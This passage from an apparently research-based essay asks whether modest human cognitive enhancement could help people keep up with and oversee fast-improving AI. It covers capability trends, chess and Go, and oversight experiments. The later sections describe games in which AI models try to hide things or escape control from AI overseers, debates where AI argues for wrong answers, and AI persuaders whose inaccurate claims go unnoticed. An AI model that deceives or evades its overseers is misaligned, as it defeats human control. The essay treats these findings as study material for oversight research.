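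According to Cotra, the estimates become so uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. The newest models also succeed at most of the tasks, so the curve passes 50% near or beyond the longest ones, where there is little data. This makes any estimate of speed very uncertain. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, and going from three and a half hours to 12 in that time means doubling every three and a half months. Using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of 12 hours, the doubling time could be as short as six weeks or as long as ten months.

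### Competing doubling times

Longer series give steadier results, though they still disagree.

| Models released | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave the seven-month figure. The other figures come from METR's January update. Adding new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, and using a later starting date shortened it to 89. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, and the correction lowered some recent horizons by up to a fifth, so 89 days is probably a little too short. A doubling time of about four months is a reasonable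 summary of recent progress on these tasks.

METR's estimate of the doubling time has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler, a forum user, redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's professionals were unusually fast or slow. Counting the professionals' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would also affect the doubling time.

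Even a correct doubling time for AI time horizons does not show how fast ability grows, because some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range in about 2023 and 2024, which probably explains some of the rapid growth in those years.

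### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one index. Its statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare systems that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. The index compares AI systems only with one another, so it shows how fast they are improving but not when they will pass a given level of human ability.

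The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Models without this step improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI also found that the index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began to grow 40 percent faster that October.

Progress looks linear on the index and exponential on METR's chart, but the two are compatible. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five index points. At that rate, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly METR's doubling time of 131 days. The figures agree partly because Naam's five-point figure came from METR's own results.

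Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether the line or the curve is right, because no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. IQ has the same defect. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" is safe only when it names the quantity that is doubling, such as the length of software tasks AI can complete.

### AI that speeds up its own development

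The pace may have risen again since late 2025. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their results on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate compares scores on Anthropic's own index, which uses tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research, but called that share very uncertain.

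Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying the material could help competitors speed up their own research (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The cause matters because acceleration driven by AI itself could continue without more people or money, while spending-driven acceleration will last only as long as spending keeps growing.

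### Lower scores on real work

The time horizons that attract attention are measured at 50% reliability, and a tool that fails half the time needs constant supervision. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. METR cannot measure horizons well at higher reliability levels, because that would take many more tasks. If GPT-5's curve held up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

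Companies have also begun to publish how well AI performs on their researchers' actual work, and the results are much lower. From these data, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the AI's favour for vague or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart and the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as high.

Some of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, who are new to it, so a task that takes the expert 16 minutes could take them as long as 160. That would cut the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. Real requests are also messier than test questions, and METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messy tasks.

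Whether AI is improving at this work depends on the measure. OpenAI first published such data in September 2026, covering January to July, and Naam read them as largely flat. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), makes that reading hard to maintain for longer tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam still finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected from METR's chart.

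METR's formula suggests how both can be true. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting the curve to OpenAI's success rates gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changes. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This is a rough fit to two data points per month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. The October value does happen to match Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing success rates for tasks under half an hour.

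### Uneven ability

The agents' success rates depend on the kind of work as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, their success rates were 69 percent on communication tasks, 58 percent on analysis and 43 percent on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

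The differences between fields are even larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model had a horizon of ten hours in one field and six minutes in another, and both doubled every four months, the second would take more than two years to reach ten hours.

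Models have made the least progress on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

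Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best when a program can check them. An overseer's job is hardest when no program can check the answers, so people may keep an advantage in judgement for longer than in coding. If they do, a small gain in judgement would be worth more to them than the software figures suggest.

### Half a standard deviation against a doubling

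Half an SD is 7.5 IQ points, about what a couple could expect from choosing the best of ten embryos if every transfer succeeded. To compare that with a doubling, one needs to know how much faster it would make a person at METR's tasks. Nobody has measured this, but ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 allows a guess, because it reflects how much people differ in the time they take. If 2.3 is one SD, a person who gains half an SD in speed works √2.3, or about 1.5, times as fast. She can finish in a day what used to take her a day and a half. An AI system's horizon grows by the same factor in

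log₂(1.5) = 0.6 doublings

A gain of half an SD in IQ would probably bring a smaller gain in speed, since speed also depends on experience. The last column of the table shows the result if the gain in speed is half as large, or a quarter of an SD.

| AI doubling time | Time to match half an SD in speed | Time to match if half the gain carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 53 days | 27 days |
| 131 days | 79 days | 39 days |
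| 7 months | 128 days | 64 days |

On software tasks with checkable answers, a one-time enhancement of half an SD delays by one to four months the point at which AI overtakes a person. To keep pace with a doubling every 131 days, that person would need another half SD every 11 weeks, or about 35 IQ points a year, even if the whole gain carried over to speed. Starting from an IQ of 100, they would reach the top of the human range in under three years.

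The delay would be longer on real research. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose only from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, AI would need almost a year to match the same human gain. Models cannot yet do some tasks usefully, such as designing new tests of AI, so for those tasks there is no doubling time to compare with the human gain.

These figures concern only the aim of matching AI, not overseeing it or solving safety problems beforehand.

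### Why the doubling cannot be extended for twenty years

A child from an embryo selected today could not start research until the late 2040s. Extending METR's trend that far gives results that depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, doubling every seven months for twenty years gives about 170 million years of full-time work for one person, while doubling every 131 days gives nearly 500 trillion years. A 1.6-fold difference in doubling time changes the result by a factor of almost three million.

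Neither result corresponds to a task that anyone could set, because METR measures a task's length by having people do it, and no person has ever completed a single task that took even a hundred years. Teams do larger projects, but METR does not count a large job as one long task if people could easily split it into independent pieces. The scale therefore stops being usable long before the end of the twenty years.

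The growth rate has also changed before, and it depends on resources that can run short. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up as it takes a larger share of computing power. When it takes 1 percent of a developer's computing power, increasing it tenfold adds 9 percent to the total. Once it takes half, doubling it adds 50 percent. Growth could instead be faster than the trend for a while if AI is already speeding up its own development, as METR believes it is at Anthropic.

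Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation of its benchmark scores "a naive forecast". While at Anthropic, METR's researchers looked for obstacles to further progress and, Infobae reports, saw none large enough to stop it in the next 12 months. They said they were not confident in that conclusion, and their understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

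## Chess and Go: human gains after machines pulled ahead

Nobody knows how far AI will pull ahead of people at research, but it pulled ahead in chess and Go years ago, and people still play, train and keep ratings in both. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the champion, in the last major match between a human and a chess program. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016.

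### The best human and the best engine

Magnus Carlsen leads FIDE's December 2026 list with a rating of 2804, followed by Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura at 2792, according to the Bulgarian news report *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (Sportal.bg, 2026). Carlsen's peak of 2882, from May 2014, is the highest rating any human has reached.

The strongest chess engine that runs on an ordinary processor is Stockfish, which is free. It is rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against one another. That is 846 points above Carlsen's rating, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that he would score 0.8 points in a hundred games, or one or two draws and no wins.

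The subtraction is not strictly valid, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other engines. Even among engines, ratings depend on the pool of opponents. CCRL also keeps lists for chess variants in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one of these lists and 3829 on another.

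Engine enthusiasts have tried to convert CCRL ratings to FIDE ratings. Two participants in a 2019 forum thread, *CCRL scaling versus human player*, thought that CCRL ratings understate how well engines would do against people. In the same thread, Laskos suggested multiplying an engine's distance from 2800 by 0.7, so that an engine rated 2300 by CCRL would play at about 2450 on FIDE's scale. He was discussing engines weaker than the best humans. If his rule also works for stronger engines, Stockfish's 3650 becomes 3395, and Carlsen could expect about 3 points in a hundred games instead of 0.8. Top players no longer play serious matches against the best engines on equal terms, so nobody can check which figure is closer.

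### Stimulants at the chessboard

A drug that made people slightly better at chess would be a human gain on this scale. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues tested two prescription stimulants and caffeine on 39 male players. On each of four days, each man took two doses of modafinil (200 mg each), methylphenidate (20 mg each), caffeine (200 mg each) or a placebo, and neither he nor the staff knew which. He played twenty 15-minute games a day against the chess program Fritz 12, which the researchers had adjusted to his strength. The analysis covered 3,059 games.

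Across all the games, none of the three substances improved the players' results. All three made the players think for longer, so they lost more games on time. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, or adjusted for the length of each game, the men scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from a European society for the study of brain drugs, describes caffeine's benefit as smaller and not statistically significant.

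The press release also gives a sense of scale. Klaus Lieb, who led the team, put the improvement from each prescription drug at "around 0.05". After a correction for the slowest players, he compared it to rising from number 5,000 in the world to number 3,500, or to having the white pieces in every game. He did not convert it into Elo points, but the formula can. If 0.05 means five extra points in a hundred games, a player who had been scoring 50 percent would now score 55 percent, and the gain is

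400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) = 35 Elo points

The review *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites the trial as evidence that methylphenidate works better than modafinil, but Lieb gave about the same figure for both drugs.

The 35 points are a best case, because leaving out games lost on time can make a drug look useful when it isn't. Suppose a man scores 50 points in a hundred games with or without the drug, but loses eight games on time with it and four without it. Excluding those games, he scores 50 out of 92 (54 percent) on the drug and 50 out of 96 (52 percent) on the placebo, so he seems to have improved by two percentage points even though his total is the same. Players also probably run out of time in harder positions than average, so excluding those games removes some of their worst positions.

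On the other hand, the drugs may have made the men think more carefully, and 15 minutes may have been too short for that to help. *Doping in chess*, a German review, says that an ordinary tournament game lasts four or five hours and that stimulants help most when people are tired. Both points suggest that the benefit could be larger in long games. Testing this would require repeating the trial at that pace, and the researchers said that a study of this size needs replication. *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*, from Mainz University Medical Center, says that they received no money from the pharmaceutical industry.

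If the same pattern holds for people who check AI systems, the effect of a stimulant would depend on their deadlines. A reviewer with a week to examine one system would have time to think longer about each part, but one who has to approve fifty changes a day would fall behind.

### What fifty more points are worth

A gain of 50 Elo points is somewhat more than the trial's best case. The table shows how much this gain would add to a player's expected score against opponents of different strengths.

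| Opponent's lead before the gain | Expected score before | Expected score after | Extra points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 36% | 43% | 6.9 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 11.8% | 2.7 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.3 |

The ratio of points won to points lost rises by a third in every row, but the number of extra points depends on the slope of the Elo curve. If E is the expected score, each additional rating point adds about

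0.00576 × E × (1 − E)

to it. The product E × (1 − E) is 0.25 when E is one half and about 0.01 when E is one hundredth, so a rating point is worth some 25 times as much in an even contest as in a hopeless one. Against Stockfish, if the two rating scales were comparable, 50 more points would bring Carlsen an extra draw about once in two hundred games.

A human gain therefore matters most around the time when the machine catches up, and in both games that time was short. Lee won one game in five against AlphaGo, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, although five games are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 50 more points, he could have expected to win 1.25 games instead of one. On its own scale, DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee at 3739 and AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, at 5185. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier version by 100 games to none. The increase in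 rating works out to about 76 points a month, enough to offset a 50-point human gain roughly every three weeks.

Chess engines improved more slowly. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another. The top rating on its list first passed 2900 in June 2006 and had reached 3238 by September 2008, an average gain of 50 points every four months, partly thanks to faster computers. The highest human rating rose by only 31 points between Kasparov's peak in 1999 and Carlsen's in 2014.

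### Learning from superhuman programs

Human players also began to learn from the programs that had beaten them. Ratings can't measure how much they learned, just as restandardised IQ scores can't measure a gain that everyone shares. If every professional improves equally, their results against one another stay the same, so Carlsen's drop from 2882 to 2804 doesn't show that he plays worse than he did in 2014.

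*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by judging the moves themselves. Shin and colleagues collected more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the chance was 51 percent after the actual move and 54 percent after the program's choice, the actual move was three percentage points worse. Shin and colleagues generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns for these estimates, about 10,000 per move.

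The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades but improved after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI programs encouraged players to abandon traditional habits and explore. They say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions, because every professional had access to the same new ideas, which left no comparison group.

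Part of the improvement could be memorisation. A professional who memorises the opening a program plays most often will score well when a similar program rates the moves, even without understanding why they work, but may not know how to respond as soon as the opponent does something unexpected. Memorisation would still improve play, because a superhuman program's estimate of who is winning is more accurate than any human's. But it would be of little use to an overseer, who has to judge unfamiliar work.

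Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach ideas instead of moves. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and so might have discovered principles that human players had missed. They looked for patterns in its neural network's activity that led it to prefer one plan over another, and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Then they picked positions that illustrated each pattern.

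Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better the second time. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but can learn. The sample is very small, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The result also doesn't show how many rating points the new ideas are worth in real games.

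If the conclusion is right, people who work alongside superhuman AI can improve in a new way, by learning from it. The grandmasters were already among the ablest players alive, so the study gives little evidence about whether someone less able could have learned the same ideas. A moderate enhancement might help people learn more of a program's ideas, even if it made no difference in a match against the program.

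### How long a human partner helped

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults an engine during the game but chooses the moves. He hoped that combining human strategic sense with machine accuracy would produce better chess than either alone. From 2004, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs.

For several years, a human and an engine together played better than either did alone. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win a freestyle tournament against a field that included grandmasters with their own engines. Neither was close to master strength, but they knew which program to trust in which kind of position and when to make it look deeper, and in this contest that skill outweighed a rating gap of hundreds of points.

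Human-computer teams were still winning such tournaments in 2014, but by 2017 an engine playing without human help had reportedly finished first in one. This suggests that human partners still improved a team's play for about a decade after Kramnik's defeat. The timing is approximate because there were few tournaments and the teams used different computers.

The benefit disappeared as engines improved, because a human partner helps the team only by overruling the engine, and only if she is right more often than it is when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about five moves in a game. If she is right about three of them, her judgement helps. As the engine improves, she will be right about two, then one, and the team would do best if she never intervened. A slightly stronger player would then add nothing either, unless she improved enough to be right in more than half of the disagreements.

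There may also be little room left to improve on the engines' play. The international federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, allows engines, and nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws. If the engines already play close to perfectly, they have reached the kind of ceiling that Engels and colleagues describe in their model of oversight, and neither a better engine nor a better human partner would win many more games.

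### How oversight differs from a match

An overseer can sometimes check a system's work without being able to beat it. If a chess engine finds a forced checkmate in five moves, a club player who would never have found the sequence can play through every defence and confirm that it works. But much of an engine's play can't be checked this way. When Stockfish ranks a quiet move highest because it leads to a slightly better position thirty moves later, even a grandmaster may have to trust the evaluation.

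Chess players also get feedback that people overseeing AI often lack. Every game has a result, so a player who copies a strange idea from an engine soon learns whether it works for him. Professional Go players might have improved much less without this feedback. Someone who approves a flawed AI system may not discover the mistake for years, or may never connect the later damage with that decision.

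Unlike players in an ordinary match, overseers can change the rules. Chess has long done this with handicaps, where the stronger side starts without a piece or gives up some moves. In 2016 Nakamura played four games against the engine Komodo with a different handicap in each. He drew three and lost one, scoring 37.5 percent, far better than he could have expected on equal terms. In a contest that close, 50 extra rating points again add nearly seven points per hundred games. For an overseer, the equivalent of a handicap might be more time, access to a system's internal workings, or permission to run it a thousand times on the same problem and compare the answers.

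A highly rated program can also have serious weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The researchers' program found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Based on ratings alone, he should have lost all of them. He won because the researchers' program had already found the weakness and he was good enough at Go to use it.

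## Oversight experiments: whether a more able overseer does better

Kellin Pelrine had to be a strong amateur to exploit KataGo's weakness, but one player's results can't show how a slightly better or worse player would have done. To learn that, experimenters have to give the same task to overseers of different ability. Engels and colleagues did so with 14 AI models, using each both as the overseer and as the system trying to get something past the overseer. Most experiments with human overseers have varied the help people received rather than their ability.

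### The same gain in three places

In Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, extra general ability helps only between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the floor is a rating of 1000 and the ceiling is 1400, and each point of general ability between them adds one point of skill, taking it from 900 to 1300. The table shows what 50 more points of general ability would do for three overseers, each facing a system with a skill of 1200.

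| Overseer's general ability | Skill at the task | Chance of catching the system |
|---|---|---|
| 900 → 950 (below the floor) | 900 → 900 | 15% → 15% |
| 1200 → 1250 (in between) | 1100 → 1150 | 36% → 43% |
| 1500 → 1550 (above the ceiling) | 1300 → 1300 | 64% → 64% |

Only the middle overseer benefits, and the size of her benefit depends on how much skill each point of general ability adds. If each point added 0.2 points of skill, the same gain in ability would take her from 36 percent to 37 percent. If it added two points, she would reach 50 percent.

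To check whether real systems follow this pattern, Engels and colleagues asked language models to write programs for a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can win by reaching the next of these numbers on each turn, and finally 21, whatever the opponent adds. The weakest models wrote programs that played about equally badly. Above that level, more able models wrote better programs until they found the winning strategy, after which extra ability made no difference. The results fit the pattern less closely among the weaker models.

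### Debates and chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues then tested four oversight games. In the debate game, an AI judge picked the winner after three rounds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, more capable judges picked the right answer more often. More capable debaters did not fool them more often, presumably because the honest debater was stronger as well as the dishonest one. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, extra ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

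In the other three games, an AI model tried to hide something or escape control while one or more others tried to stop it. Extra ability helped the overseers more than their opponents in two of these games, but in the third, which involved inspecting code, it helped the opponents more. So the same gain in human ability could help a lot on one oversight task and very little on another.

An overseer too weak to check a system directly might first check a less capable one and, after coming to trust it, use it to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

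For example, suppose an overseer catches a system of equal ability 85 percent of the time, and a point of general ability is worth a point of skill to both sides. If the system is 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 36 percent of the time. A step of 200 points succeeds 64 percent of the time, so a chain of two succeeds 41 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.64). If the overseer at the start of the chain were 50 points more able, each step would span only 175 points and the chain would succeed 45 percent of the time. The extra 50 points would therefore add four percentage points to the chain's success rate, compared with seven for a single step.

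Engels and colleagues used the slopes they measured to estimate that nested oversight of a system 400 points stronger would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent of the time in the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest rate of the four. But that rate is barely better than guessing, since a debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a player who moved at random would almost never win the other games.

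All the overseers in these games were AI models. Engels and colleagues measured their general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. Nobody knows how many Arena points five IQ points would be worth, or whether people's skill at oversight rises with ability in the same way. The experiment also shares a weakness with the cohort studies, because it compared different models instead of making one model slightly more able and testing it again.

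### People as judges of AI debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters argued about texts that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after reading a debate and 60 percent of the time without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception by AI. When AI models judged the debates, the more able ones did better at every level of debater skill, which agrees with the later result from Engels and colleagues. But when a single AI adviser argued unopposed for one answer, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more skilled.

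Much of the improvement from 60 to 88 percent probably came from the hidden texts. The debaters could use evidence the judges had never seen, so even a biased account of it was informative. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no hidden evidence, and found that debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges without using hidden texts. The 507 judges had no expertise in the ten topics, all little-known scientific and technological developments. One was mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. About half the judges in each condition started with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much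 more knowledgeable AI model, and each wrote three messages of up to 100 words.

Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3 percent correct to 57.6 percent, while those who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). Debate clearly helped, but judges still did not do much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate before answering again added nothing. An organisation can therefore get some of the benefit of a more able judge by using more judges. If three people are each right 57.6 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will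 be right 61 percent of the time, which a single judge could match only by improving nearly four percentage points. Real judges often share misconceptions, so the benefit of a simple majority is usually smaller.

Judges' confidence after the debate also helped predict whether they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all judges. Only about a quarter of judges were that confident. A company could accept the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else.

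Results for AI judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues did not instruct the judges to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The weakest judges may be the easiest to mislead, but ability does not fully explain the results, since two other strong models barely changed.

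*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) compared human and AI judges on factual claims about COVID-19, on which many people have strong opinions. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, while AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time. That difference is larger than the gain anyone could expect from a moderate enhancement, but an organisation that uses an AI judge has to decide whether to trust it.

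### General ability and knowledge of the subject

None of these experiments compared experts with non-experts. That comparison would be useful, but it would not show what enhancement could do, because an expert in contract law differs from other people mainly in knowing contract law, which no drug would supply. A lawyer of average ability may well catch errors in a contract that a brilliant physicist would miss.

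The closest evidence on general ability comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

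People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting its initial answer every time, but they would then have caught none of its errors, and catching errors is the point of oversight. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38 percent) in which the model was initially wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model simply changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or put together the correct answer from what it told them. The percentages imply that participants also ended up with the wrong answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases in which the model was initially right.

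After the main task, participants took four short reasoning tests. Those who did better at numeracy or logical syllogisms were slightly more accurate (correlations of 0.25 and 0.15, respectively). Scores on the other two tests, one of which measures whether people resist an obvious but wrong answer, were not significantly related to accuracy. Numeracy no longer predicted accuracy in an analysis that controlled for the question's topic and other factors.

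Even if the correlation of 0.25 were entirely causal, it would imply a small benefit. With only four questions each, people's scores would have an SD of about 23 percentage points. A drug that raised numeracy by 0.2 SD, about the average effect of methylphenidate on cognitive tests, would then raise accuracy by

0.2 × 0.25 × 23 = 1.2 percentage points

A gain equivalent to five IQ points, or a third of an SD, would add about two. Numeracy is not the same as general ability, and a short test measures it imperfectly, so the true effect of ability could be larger, though it could also be zero.

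More effort did not help much either. Recchia and colleagues told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if the same model learned to imitate their questioning and became accurate enough on other questions. This had no significant effect on the participants' own accuracy. In a second study, participants researched an AI system's longer answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A stimulant that makes people work longer might therefore only make an overseer more confident in a wrong answer.

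Knowledge seems to matter more. In a more optimistic experiment from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment. They found that on factual exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that many of them answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things with every generation of models.

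Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI together usually did better than either alone if the people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse if the AI was better. Similarly, in freestyle chess, human partners helped until the engines became too strong. Where people are only slightly worse than the AI, a small gain in their ability could decide whether their corrections do more good than harm.

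### What happens when the AI argues back

An overseer may also have to resist a system arguing for the wrong answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI models and skilled people are. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

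The debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points, but the coaching itself added only about one point, which could be chance. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo, but they had years, rather than hours, to study such programs.

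The debaters in this experiment were persuaders, not judges. Their results show that very skilled people could not match the AI models at persuasion, but do not show that an AI model could easily persuade those same people. The experiment also did not measure accuracy, because agreement with a policy has no right answer.

It does contain some evidence about resistance to persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Knowledge may give some protection, but these figures measure only how much further the AI moved each group than people did, not its total effect. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that the researchers found inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

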